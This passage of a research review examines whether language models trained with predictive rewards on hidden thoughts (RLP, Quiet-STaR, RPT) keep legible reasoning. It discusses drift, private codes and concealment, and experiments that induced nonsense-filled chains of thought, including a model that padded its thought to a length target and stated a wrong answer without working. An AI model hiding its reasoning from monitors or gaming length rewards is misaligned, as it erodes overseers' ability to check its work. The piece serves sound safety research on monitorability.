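Shortening the thoughts in stages worked better than starting with short ones. With 8-token thoughts, Mistral 7B averaged 41.7 on four tests of commonsense and school mathematics after staged training, compared with 34.5 when it had learned 8-token thoughts from the start. In an example about bolts of fabric, the staged model's thoughts included "1/2." and "2 + 1", which are compressed but can be followed by a reader who has seen the question.

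The last stage removes the thoughts. The model goes back to ordinary prediction, and its reward at each token is

$$r_j=\mathcal{L}^{\text{thought}}_j-\mathcal{L}^{\text{no thought}}_j$$

where each 𝓛 is a loss, the negative log-probability of the true token. The first comes from the version with 8-token thoughts and the second from the model in training. This turns the predictive-gain reward around. The prediction made with a thought is now the baseline, and the model earns a positive reward when it predicts better without one.

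Mistral 7B finished with an average score of 41.0, compared with 32.0 for the original model, and was as fast as the original. It produced its first token in 0.028 seconds, whereas Quiet-STaR with 16-token thoughts took 0.738. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 48.7 to 54.4, though it had scored 57.5 with 16-token thoughts. Removing the thoughts gradually mattered here as well, because when the researchers removed Mistral's 16-token thoughts in one step, its four scores averaged only 35.8.

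Huang and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised its reasoning. The scores are consistent with that but don't establish it, because they compared the model with the original and not with one given ordinary training on the same mathematical web pages. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the text itself. The runs were also very small, with 50 to 100 steps per stage and eight passages per step.

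This is the extreme case for anyone who wants to read a model's thoughts, because the model no longer writes any between tokens. It could still write out its reasoning when prompted. Taking the majority answer from six written solutions per problem raised its GSM8K score from 43.3 to 52.4.

### How close any of this is to pretraining scale

These runs were smaller than the papers' token counts suggest, because only some of the tokens were scored. RLP scored one token per document, so its runs of 170 million tokens (200 steps of 512 documents each) scored 102,400 positions, or about one token in 1,660. At the same rate, its main run of a billion tokens would have scored about 600,000 positions. RPT's 1,000 steps covered 256,000. Ordinary pretraining scores every token, which means trillions for a large model.

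RLP's largest jump in scores came on the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where it used 250 million tokens containing only about 150,000 scored positions. The comparison model instead trained on another 200 billion ordinary tokens, 800 times as many. This shows that a small amount of RLP can change a model's scores a great deal, but the rewards were applied only at the very end of a long pretraining run, when the model's habits of language were already well established.

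Cost is the main obstacle to going further. With 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, the model may have to write

$$16\times 2{,}048=32{,}768$$

tokens for every position that it scores. Scoring every token of a trillion-token corpus would therefore take up to

$$10^{12}\times 32{,}768\approx 3.3\times 10^{16}$$

generated tokens. That is more than 1,600 times the 20 trillion tokens in Nemotron's whole pretraining.

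The gap between RLP and ordinary pretraining is even larger when measured in computing operations. For a model with N parameters, writing a token takes about 2N operations and training on a token takes about 6N. RLP does both for each token of a thought, so it uses about 8N, while ordinary pretraining uses about 6N for each token of text. Scoring one position can therefore take as many operations as ordinary training on about 44,000 tokens.

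These figures are upper limits, because a thought can end early. They also help check whether it was fair to compare RLP with 170 million tokens to ordinary pretraining with 6 billion. Scoring 102,400 positions would need at most 3.4 billion tokens of thought, which take about as much compute as 4.5 billion tokens of ordinary training. So giving ordinary pretraining 6 billion tokens was fair, and probably generous.

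Sampling one position per document takes much less compute, but still a lot on a large corpus. A trillion tokens would contain about 600 million of these positions, and their thoughts could total 20 trillion tokens, as many as Nemotron was pretrained on. A well-funded developer could pay for that, but would need a strong reason to spend a second pretraining budget on thoughts.

Several changes would reduce the compute required. RLP lost less than a point when it used four thoughts per position instead of 16, which cuts the compute for generating thoughts by a factor of four. A developer could also score only hard tokens, as RPT does, or score whole sentences instead of individual tokens. RLPT generates eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens for each sentence. For a 25-token sentence, that is up to about 2,600 generated tokens per token of text, less than a tenth of RLP's figure for scoring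 every position. A trillion-token corpus would still require up to 2.6 × 10^15 generated tokens.

Very short thoughts would save the most compute, but RLP made the model worse when thoughts were limited to 64 tokens. For now, the compute required favours a brief stage near the end of pretraining or during mid-training, on selected text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues similarly describe RLP as bringing reinforcement learning to the last phase of pretraining.

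### Starting earlier

Rewards have to start early to form a model's first habits of reasoning. Even in RLP's earliest test, the model had trained on 4 trillion tokens of human and synthetic text before it received any reward.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues at Harvard (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning much earlier in pretraining and to a smaller model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematical text, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with outcome reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers.

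Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of the copy saved after 4 billion tokens from about 2 per cent to about 18 per cent. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual sequence of fine-tuning on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning. However, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed, and the 18 per cent comes from runs that succeeded. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Bansal and colleagues say more cautiously that reinforcement learning can help substantially after 25 per cent of pretraining.

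On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, reinforcement learning alone compared less favorably with fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining substantially increased the benefit of reinforcement learning, but a model four times the size benefited no more than the small one. Pretraining data may therefore determine how early a model can learn from its own reasoning.

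These rewards were based on whether the model's final answers to set problems were correct. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning can sometimes improve the model very early in pretraining, but a predictive-gain reward on ordinary text might require more or less pretraining first.

In the same paper, fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered the model's average on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged. If that holds for larger models, developers would have a reason to shorten or postpone the fine-tuning that normally teaches a model to write its reasoning.

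Other groups have also begun to combine pretraining with reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch, using a judge to compare possible continuations of ordinary documents. Early in training, when the model's own continuations were poor, it learned mostly from the original text and a stronger model's rewrites. The judge could prefer the model's own continuations later, once they had improved. The model wrote no thoughts, so the experiment shows only that rewards on ordinary text are feasible from the start of training.

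*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines pretraining text, mid-training text and the model's own successful answers into one stream, with a single loss. They tested this on a 124-million-parameter model, using reasoning puzzles that a program can check. For the same total computation, training on the mixed stream gave higher accuracy than training in separate stages. The framework also accepts rewards that vary continuously, so it could use a predictive-gain reward. The model would then keep training on human writing while it learned from its own thoughts.

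### Use in released models

The papers on RLP, RPT, RLPT and thinking mid-training come from companies that also release language models, but they describe research experiments, not how a product was trained. NVIDIA's RLP paper used Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 after its full 20 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining as the comparison model, so the standard version of that base model did not depend on RLP.

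The papers don't show whether a developer has since used such a reward in a released model, and outsiders could easily miss it. The RLP stage in the 12-billion-parameter experiment used about 0.001 per cent as many tokens as the pretraining before it, so a model report that listed only data sources and token totals could omit the stage and still give accurate figures. Readers could tell whether a model had been rewarded for its thoughts before post-training only if the developer stated the training objective used at each stage.

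## What the reward leaves open about the wording of a thought

A thought affects a predictive-gain reward only by changing the probability that the model assigns to the true text. Two thoughts that lead to the same probability earn the same reward, even if one is a clear English sentence and the other is a string of fragments.

A garbled thought can receive a higher reward than a plain one. In the passage about plants, the no-think baseline gives "sunlight" a probability of 0.10. If the plain thought "plants get their energy from the sun" raises the probability to 0.40 and "sun sun plnt lite" raises it to 0.45, the plain thought's reward is ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.386 and the garbled one's is ln(0.45/0.10) = 1.504. If the group contains only these two thoughts, their advantages are −0.118 and 0.118, so the update makes the garbled thought more likely and the plain one less likely. These numbers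 are invented, but nothing in the reward rules out such a result.

### What indifference permits

If both thoughts had raised the probability to 0.40, the update would have favoured neither. Under the update rule that Hatamizadeh and colleagues use in their four-thought illustration, the odds between a garbled thought g and a plain thought p change like this:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(g)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(p)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(p)}\,\exp\big(0.5\,(A_g-A_p)\big)$$

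Here π is the probability of writing a thought and A is its advantage. When the advantages are equal, the odds don't change, so a model that starts out a thousand times more likely to write the plain thought stays that way. With rewards of 1.504 and 1.386 in a group of four, each update multiplies the odds by about 1.08 in favor of the other thought. The two thoughts would then be equally likely after about 88 updates on that passage.

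In real training, most passages appear only once, and the model would rarely sample such an unlikely thought. Garbled wording can therefore spread only if the same kind of garbling helps with many different passages. Dropping articles or repeating key words might help that widely, but a string of symbols that happens to help with one sentence would not.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a formal version of the indifference argument for outcome reinforcement learning. They define a model's language drift as

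$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where P^HL is the distribution of thoughts and answers that people would write for a prompt x. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how much worse the model π predicts that human writing than a perfect predictor would. They prove that outcome reinforcement learning lets drift grow without limit while the expected reward never falls. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples that include thoughts keeps drift below a finite bound.

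The first proof works because thoughts can change without affecting the answers, so it should also hold for a predictive-gain reward. Mixing ordinary pretraining into an RLP run would not restore the bound, since the documents don't contain the model's thoughts. It would still regularly train the same weights to predict human prose, which might help keep the thoughts legible.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward. But drift needn't make the thoughts less legible, because, as they acknowledge, it can grow through the answers alone while the thoughts stay the same. A reward for correct answers is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer, whereas people's answers vary. The proof doesn't apply to RLP, because a log-probability reward is highest when the model's predictions match the true distribution of human text.

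Sullivan and Koller stress that permitting drift is different from causing it. They suspect that drift is a side effect of learning tasks that require new behaviour. In their tests on small models, drift appeared in two that had a lot to learn about school mathematics. It was almost absent in a third, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. It is unclear whether RLP would cause drift, because base models are already very good at predicting text, but writing a thought first is new to them.

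### Useless habits and random drift

There are at least six possible causes of strange wording in a model's thoughts:

- a more efficient notation
- a useless habit that training happened to reinforce
- filler that helps the model abandon a failing approach
- deliberate concealment
- random drift
- a clash between two learned habits

Concealment is the least likely cause, because RLP and Quiet-STaR don't penalise a thought for its content, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. Filler makes more sense in a long attempt at a hard problem than in a short remark about the next word. A clash of habits is possible. RLP's instruction asks a base model to think about a document and then continue it, and the model may start continuing it too early. That would produce muddled thoughts, though probably readable ones. Useless habits, random drift and efficient notation follow more directly from how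 the reward works.

Useless habits arise because the update reinforces every token of a successful thought. The forum essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls the result vestigial reasoning, after organs that lost their function through evolution. Its main evidence comes from a model that assessed loan applications and was rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants. After training, 99.5 per cent of its recommendations matched the rule. Andy Arditi then forced the model to give its recommendation without reasoning first. The share that matched fell to 73.6 per cent, or 81.3 per cent when he also removed the request for reasoning from the instructions.

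The essay concludes that the model could do most of the task without its thoughts, and attributes the loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion may be too strong, because if guessing would match the rule half the time, the model kept only 48 to 63 per cent of its advantage over guessing without them. The thoughts may therefore still have mattered. They were also written in ordinary prose, so the experiment is evidence of useless reasoning rather than illegible reasoning.

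Under a predictive-gain reward, a useless token that appears equally often in good and bad thoughts rises in probability about as often as it falls. It spreads if it tends to appear with something useful, or by chance. RLP leaves a lot of room for chance because a thought of up to 2,048 tokens gets a single score that depends on one token of the document. Comparing 16 thoughts about the same passage removes some noise but can't show which part of a thought helped.

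A length penalty would probably remove many useless tokens, but the essay advises against one because the model might learn to hide more reasoning in fewer words. RLP sets an upper limit on the length of a thought but doesn't penalize length below that limit.

Wording can also drift at random, without any chance association with reward. If a change in wording doesn't affect the model's predictions, no term in RLP's loss reverses it, because RLP has no KL penalty. Small random changes can add up over a long run, though they also partly cancel out. RLP's runs on 170 million tokens lasted only 200 updates, too few to show how far the wording would drift during months of pretraining.

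### Pressure to shorten thoughts

A model might also drift into a terse notation that people can't follow. The best evidence against strong pressure of this kind comes from RLP's tests of different length limits on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Limit on each thought, in tokens | Mathematics | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.12 | 21.88 | 11.50 |
| 256 | 5.02 | 23.14 | 14.08 |
| 512 | 22.63 | 26.67 | 24.65 |
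| 1,024 | 45.65 | 32.14 | 38.89 |
| 2,048 | 48.06 | 36.29 | 42.17 |
| 4,096 | 47.98 | 36.45 | 42.21 |
| No RLP | 35.96 | 32.11 | 34.03 |

Limiting the model's thoughts to 64 tokens lowered its GSM8K score from 54.16 to 2.84. The drop should have been smaller if the model could easily have written its reasoning in a dense code. It also gives developers who want good test scores a strong reason to allow long thoughts.

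However, the table doesn't show whether a model with plenty of room would write less. The scores come from test questions that need worked solutions, while the reward in training comes from predicting the next token, which may need only a short thought. Hatamizadeh and colleagues print a thought of only 44 words about a news article.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded thoughts for raising the log-probability of a reference answer, and in every setting the thoughts became shorter early in training. Their length later recovered on mathematics problems with short, checkable answers. On long-form answers, the thoughts stayed very short, and the model did about as well as one fine-tuned to answer without thinking. Using a KL penalty or a length reward to keep the thoughts long made performance worse.

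The logarithm may be partly responsible, since rewards based on plain probability did not shorten thoughts on the checkable problems. Suppose a long thought is equally likely to raise the probability of the true text from 0.10 to 0.40 or to lower it to 0.001. On average, the thought raises the probability by 0.10 but lowers its natural logarithm by 1.61, so a short thought that changes nothing would score better under a logarithmic reward. RLP also uses logarithms, so it could favour short, low-risk thoughts while a model is still learning to think usefully.

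RLP's division by length doesn't clearly favor short or long thoughts, since it helps short ones that score above average and hurts short ones that score below it.

A short thought can still be legible, but the results on long-form answers suggest that the model may write so little that a monitor has hardly anything to read.

### Private codes

A private code can develop only if the model writes it and predicts better with it in context. In RLP and Quiet-STaR, the same network does both, so no other model or person needs to understand the thought.

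RLP, which updates only the thought tokens, can select odd wording that already helps the model predict, but it doesn't directly train the model to make better use of that wording. Quiet-STaR does, through its extra loss on the real text. Zelikman and colleagues note that the model learns how to use thoughts from the thoughts themselves, and they blame this circularity for much of the instability in training. It could also help a code develop. If an odd phrase appeared and the model learned to use it, the phrase would earn more reward and become more common.

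RLP weakens this loop but doesn't remove it, since changing how a network writes can also change how it predicts. A model also may not need special training to understand a code. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which prompts alone got models to compress text into a form readable to models but not to people.

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether shared weights lead to a private code. Its model reads a question and writes a thought, then has to answer from the thought alone. The reward is the log-probability the model gives the correct answer minus the log-probability an untrained copy gives that answer after writing its own thought. Training also improves the model's use of its thoughts, as in Quiet-STaR. All the information about the question has to pass through the thought, so a code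 would be especially useful.

The researchers accept that the model could in principle hide the question or the answer in an unnatural code, but their results suggest that it mostly didn't. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B listed the numbers in a long addition problem and gave a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time and wrote down each subtotal. Its thoughts on school mathematics also helped Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2, a much weaker model, predict the answers.

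This is good evidence against a completely private code but weaker evidence against a partly private one, because a thought that ends with the correct number would help GPT-2 even if it couldn't understand the steps before it. Viteri and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which they say is part of the reason the thoughts were readable. RLP has no such penalty, but it puts less pressure on the model to invent a code because the model can still see the document when it predicts.

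If codes develop, they may differ from one training run to the next. Sullivan and Koller trained each of their models five times and tested how well the other four runs could guess an answer from part of one run's reasoning. In the two models that drifted, runs trained with reinforcement learning were worse at this than fine-tuned runs. A model trained with the same recipe may therefore be poor at interpreting another run's reasoning. But unrelated models were also worse at using these thoughts, so the thoughts may have become less clear in general.

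### Forces that favour ordinary language

A model that has been through most of its pretraining starts reinforcement learning with a very strong tendency to write human language. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues expected the model's thoughts to be at least partly understandable, even though they included no term in the training objective to keep them readable.

Reinforcement learning also tends to make only small changes to a model's existing behaviour. The model trains on its own output, so each update acts on text that was already reasonably likely under the model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on language models and robot models. Among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning favoured those closest to the original model, as measured by KL divergence,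 while fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far from it.

This is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's proof that drift has a limit under fine-tuning but none under reinforcement learning. They prove what could happen in the worst case and measure distance from human language, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues study what usually happens and measure distance from the starting model. A model that starts close to human language will probably stay fairly close during a short run of RLP. A much longer run could still move it far away in many small steps, and a model rewarded very early in pretraining would start with a weaker tendency to use human language.

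The task encourages ordinary wording too, because the text to be predicted is usually human prose and one way to predict it is to draft something similar. In an example from Zelikman and colleagues, the model thinks after the words "The first of these tends to" on a page about proofs. Its thought includes "to be the more difficult", and the page goes on to call this step the "trickiest for students". The thought is both useful and readable because it is close to the real continuation. RLP's instruction to continue in the style of the document also encourages such drafts.

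RLP's reward scores only one token, and the amount of text a reward covers may also affect how coherent the thoughts are. Zelikman and colleagues had the impression that thoughts became more coherent when the reward depended on several future tokens instead of one. They didn't measure this, but it makes sense, because a stray hint can be enough to predict one word, while predicting a longer passage takes a more developed idea.

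### Guessing the target and copying it

Thoughts that resemble the next words are relevant to a criticism by Dong and colleagues, who say that Quiet-STaR rewards a model for repeating the target. They report no test of this claim, and the model can't copy a target it hasn't seen. It can only guess the target from the prefix, perhaps with help from its memory of similar documents.

A software error could expose the target, though. Quiet-STaR processes a whole passage at once and uses a mask to hide the later tokens from each thought. If the mask failed, the reward would strongly favour copying the target. Training on the same document several times could also let the model memorise the target.

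Limiting the length of a thought wouldn't prevent copying in RLP, because the target is a single token, which fits into any thought. In Viteri and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia articles, by contrast, the thought was shorter than the text to be predicted, so it couldn't hold all of that text.

Without a leak, a bare guess doesn't earn anything on average. Suppose that "sunlight" follows a passage 80 per cent of the time and "light" 20 per cent, and that the model already predicts these probabilities without thinking. It now writes one of the two words as its thought, choosing each as often as it occurs, and then gives that word a probability of 0.9. The guess is right 68 per cent of the time, and the average reward is

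$$0.68\ln 0.9+0.32\ln 0.1-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx-0.31$$

The model would have done better without the thought. If it gave the guess only the weight it deserved, its prediction would return to 80 and 20 per cent and the average reward would be zero.

A guess can earn a reward when the model has worked something out while writing the thought. In a problem where 3 and then 4 of 16 eggs are used, the thought "16 − 3 − 4 = 9, so the next number is 9" contains both the working and the guess. "Probably 9" is just as legible but doesn't show how the model got there. Both thoughts earn the same reward if they make the true token equally likely.

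RPT requires the model to state a guess, and its sample thoughts include reasons. In one, the document so far ends with "go over some", and the model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods" because educational texts often continue that way. This reasoning is easy to follow, but it is mostly about how such documents are written and contains little about how the model would solve a problem of its own.

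## How readable the thoughts have been in experiments

The RLP paper prints one thought from a model rewarded for better predictions, and the Quiet-STaR and RPT papers print a few each. Nearly all are in understandable English, but the samples are small and come from short training runs. Outcome reinforcement learning has produced much stranger text, and some of the conditions behind it could also arise when a model trains on ordinary documents.

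### Fifty thoughts from RLP

Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant to the text. The one they print is about a news article on a competition for West Virginia schoolchildren to make ornaments for a holiday tree. The passage stops at "The four winning classes will". The thought begins "The article is outlining contest logistics." It continues with a guess that the next sentence will add a detail, such as what the winners receive, and ends with a reminder to keep the neutral tone of a news story.

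This thought is easy to follow, but it contains no intermediate steps, so it shows little about how the model writes when it has something to compute. It also fits poorly with the researchers' general description of the thoughts as mirroring the document's tone "without meta-commentary", since it is entirely commentary on the article.

The paper doesn't state which model or stage of training the 50 thoughts came from, or how the readers judged them. It also has no matching sample from before RLP, so we can't tell whether or how RLP changed the clarity of the thoughts.

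Even if all 50 thoughts were perfectly legible, the sample could not rule out a fair amount of illegible text. Let p be the share of all thoughts that are illegible. The chance that 50 random thoughts include none of them is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5 per cent when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058$$

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, finding no illegible thoughts in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as 5.8 per cent. If 1 per cent of thoughts were illegible, a sample of that size would miss them about 60 per cent of the time. An RLP run of 200 updates produces about 1.6 million thoughts, so a rate of 5.8 per cent would mean about 95,000 illegible ones, enough for reinforcement learning to act on. The researchers would have needed about 3,000 thoughts, all of them legible, to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent.

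The conditions also favoured clear English. For RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues instructed the model to think briefly, sampled its tokens at a fairly cautious temperature of 0.7, and limited the main run, on a billion tokens, to about 1,200 updates. They trained some versions with a KL penalty but compared only the test scores, so it is unclear whether the penalty affected the wording.

### Samples from Quiet-STaR and RPT

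The thoughts from Quiet-STaR are rougher. In one example from Zelikman and colleagues, the model generates a thought after the words "magnesium nitride can be" on a web page about chemistry. The thought starts with a stray "1 --", continues "so the equation of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride is", and breaks off in the middle of the equation. The next words on the page are "formed by heating the metal". The researchers suggest that the thought helped because in it the model recalled that the reaction starts with magnesium.

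A reader can see what the thought is about, despite its meaningless start and missing end. Quiet-STaR's thoughts have a fixed length, so the model can't end a thought early or extend it. Some of the roughness probably comes from that limit rather than from the reward. The researchers chose these examples because the thoughts had helped the model's predictions, so the examples aren't a random sample.

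No term in Quiet-STaR's training rewards readability, but using a single output layer for both thinking and predicting probably helps. Zelikman and colleagues tried separate layers, but training was so unstable that the model never learned. With a shared layer, the thoughts come from the same part of the network that produces ordinary text. This makes them more likely to be readable at the start of training, though a model could still give ordinary tokens private meanings.

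The thoughts may also change during training. Test scores eventually fell in several runs, and the researchers suspected that the role of the thoughts was shifting, because training did not target those tests. They did not compare early and late thoughts to check this.

Quiet-STaR's effect on the model's visible reasoning is easier to judge. The paper prints five solutions from each of three models to a problem about a woman who has 16 duck eggs a day, uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each. The correct answer is $18 a day. The original Mistral 7B and a version with ordinary training on mathematical web pages each got one of the five right. The Quiet-STaR version, which also wrote hidden thoughts as it went, got four right.

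The model trained by rewarding hidden thoughts wrote solutions that are easy to read, if stilted. Several state a number, then explain on the next line what it is. The one that failed repeated the same unfinished subtraction line after line. The version with ordinary training produced the least coherent text, a long imitation of a classroom conversation in which the arithmetic makes no sense. On this question, rewarding hidden thoughts did not make the written reasoning harder to follow, but five answers to one question can't establish a trend.

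RPT's thoughts are longer and more conversational. In one rambling but legible example from Dong and colleagues, the model has to predict the next token in a document that compares fractions and has reached "20 > 18 x". It considers whether the token is a number, a formatting symbol or another multiplication sign. It then works through some possible fractions, objects to its own ideas several times and settles on "4".

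Dong and colleagues also compared 200 RPT thoughts about next tokens with 200 thoughts in which the original model solved mathematics problems. They found 161.8 per cent more use of what they call the hypothesis pattern in the RPT thoughts, and 26.2 per cent more of the deduction pattern. However, these figures come from counting keywords. A response shows the hypothesis pattern if it contains "probably" or "something like", even if the rest is nonsense. The comparison also changes both the model and the task. People, too, would probably use such words more often when guessing the next word of a document than when solving an equation.

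The published RPT thoughts begin "Okay, I need to figure out" and refer to the document as something "the user" wrote. RPT's model most likely picked up these chat-model habits before the rewards began, when it learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and evidently kept them largely intact through a thousand updates. RPT is therefore better evidence that an established style can persist under these rewards than of what style a base model would develop.

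### Testing the thoughts on another model

A simple test for a private code is to give the thought c to a second model m and measure how much it improves that model's prediction of the same text:

$$G_m(c)=\log p_m(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log p_m(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

If, during training, the thoughts become more useful to the model that writes them while G_m stays near zero, the wording has probably become private to that model. If both rise together, other models can still use much of the useful information in the thoughts.

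Viteri and colleagues ran a version of this test on ordinary text as well as on the school mathematics problems. Their model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote a thought of up to 50 tokens and then predicted the next 100 tokens from the thought alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the average log-probability of the true tokens from −3.20 to −2.56. In a separate set of six runs, Mistral wrote the thoughts and Llama read them. As Mistral's thoughts became more useful to Mistral during training, they also became more useful to Llama.

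One example is about apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. In its thought, the untrained model criticizes the article for being formal and technical. The trained model writes "Compressed text:" and then repeats the article's opening in slightly shorter form. This thought is readable because Viteri and colleagues' model no longer has access to the article when it makes its prediction, so copying the main facts into the thought is very useful. That reason doesn't apply to RLP, where the model can still see the article and gains little by copying it.

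In the arithmetic example, the model added 15 numbers correctly and gave the total. It still had room in its thought, and it continued with "Spoiler: to solve the problem, just add continuously", which is harmless filler in plain English.

Viteri and colleagues also damaged the thoughts, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters, and measured how much worse the predictions became. They compared their model, which saw only the thought, with a version that also saw the article. Damaging a fifth of the thought lowered the log-probability by 0.24 more for the model that saw only the thought, and damaging all of it lowered it by 0.98 more. A model that can see the document, like RLP's, therefore seems to depend less on what its thoughts contain. That gives it less need for a code, but the results with other readers may not apply to it, because they are reported only for models that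 had to rely on their thoughts.

Besides the KL penalty, other features of the training also kept the wording close to ordinary language. The researchers froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, and each run took about ten hours. A high G_m would not guarantee that a person could read the thought, because another model can sometimes use text that a person can't follow. The researchers leave studies with human readers to future work.

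### Sampling temperature and nonsense tokens

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an attempt to produce illegible reasoning on purpose. In the autumn of 2025, a team in SPAR, a research mentoring programme in AI safety, trained two small models on mathematics problems with known answers. Both models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Another language model graded the readability of their thoughts from 0 to 100.

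The most effective method was to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If a model gives token i a probability p_i at the normal temperature of 1, then at temperature T it picks that token with probability

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose one sensible token competes with 10,000 nonsensical ones, each a hundred-millionth as likely. These invented numbers give the following rates:

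| Temperature | Nonsense tokens per million | Where experiments used it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.04 | RLP |
| 0.8 | 1 | RPT |
| 1.0 | 100 | SPAR comparison run |
| 1.3 | 7,000 | SPAR, little or no nonsense |
| 1.5 | 44,000 | SPAR, frequent nonsense |

Real models have more complicated probability distributions, but the effect is similarly steep. At a higher temperature, a model therefore produces far more nonsense that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

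Several models wrote more and more nonsense during training at a temperature of 1.5 with a small bonus for unpredictable text, while their accuracy on GSM8K held steady or improved. In one example, a model works out how many weeks of babysitting will pay for a phone. It correctly subtracts a $240 trade-in from the $800 price and divides the remaining $560 by $80 a week, but fragments of computer code, Thai, Korean and other languages appear between these steps. The team saw little or no nonsense when they removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3.

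Some of this could have been noise from sampling at a high temperature, so the team tested whether a model would still do it at a lower one. They trained a model at temperature 1.5 on about 64,000 problems, this time without the bonus, and then sampled from it at 1.0. It still wrote some nonsense tokens, so it had learned to produce them. The tokens mostly replaced filler, such as the first word of a sentence, and the model usually continued its reasoning despite them.

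Several of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", turned up in runs with different random seeds, which is unlikely to be pure chance. The original model may already have had a slight tendency to produce them, or they may be especially easy to ignore. When the team asked a model what its strange tokens meant, it couldn't explain them. This is weak evidence against a code, because a model may not be able to describe its own habits.

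The team concludes that the models had learned to ignore the nonsense. This is plausible, since the examples contain all the necessary arithmetic in readable form, but the team did not test it by removing the nonsense. They suggest a good way to test it, which is to train two copies of the original model on the same thoughts, one with the nonsense and one without, and compare their performance. Deleting the tokens from a finished thought would be less conclusive, because the model might do worse just from seeing text unlike its own.

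### Rewarding strange text and limiting length

The SPAR team also reversed the KL penalty, so that models received more reward for moving away from the original model's wording. The models often solved the problem in normal English and then added a long tail of junk, such as the same two punctuation marks repeated hundreds of times. The junk increased the reward without interfering with the reasoning.

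Even this pressure had little effect at a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, models with a reversed penalty often stayed fully legible through two passes over the training problems. Evidently, a model needs some chance of producing odd text before training can reinforce it, even when odd text is directly rewarded.

A model given limits on length shortened its reasoning but kept it in ordinary language, so these limits did not produce an efficient private notation either. The team told the model to answer in about 10 tokens on some problems and about 500 on others, and rewarded it for staying close to the target. After 8,000 examples, it used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and got 86.5 per cent of them right, compared with 88.8 per cent on the 500-token problems.

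In a longer run with a target of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped reasoning. In one problem, a runner finishes a 200-metre race in 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds, and the model has to work out how far ahead he finishes. The slower runner covers 8 metres a second, so the answer is 56 metres. In its thought, the model repeats that the result is 14 metres, without any calculation. It had learned to fill exactly 50 tokens instead of solving the problem.

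A schedule that lowered the target gradually brought the average response down to about 180 tokens. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent, but the text stayed generally legible. These results are consistent with RLP's large losses under a 64-token limit. Small models seem to lose the ability to solve problems before they find a compact code for the solution. The team acknowledges that a larger model might do better.

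Training a model to write longer thoughts than it needs may make them less readable. A commenter on the project describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events. Its thoughts kept getting shorter, so the commenter penalised it when their length fell outside a set range. A range of 200 to 1,000 tokens gave normal thoughts, 800 to 1,200 gave strange ones, and a still longer target gave complete gibberish. The thoughts became strange faster at higher temperatures. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model with nothing useful to add may pad its thoughts with nonsense.

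RLP doesn't pressure the model to keep writing, because it sets only an upper limit on length and the model can end a thought early. Quiet-STaR's fixed length does force the model to continue, but only for a few tokens at a time.

### Illegible reasoning that models still use

The small models in the SPAR experiments seemed to ignore the nonsense in their thoughts, but larger models may not. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose graded the legibility of 14 models' thoughts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their thoughts, then gave their final answers in clear language. The thoughts of Anthropic's Claude models were much more legible.

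Reinforcement learning is the likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made both R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text. The reasoning also became less legible as it went on. In one example, R1 starts a chemistry question in normal English. It later writes "benz Sibelius" where it evidently means benzyne, a reactive molecule. Near the end, only scattered words are relevant, and then the model gives its answer.

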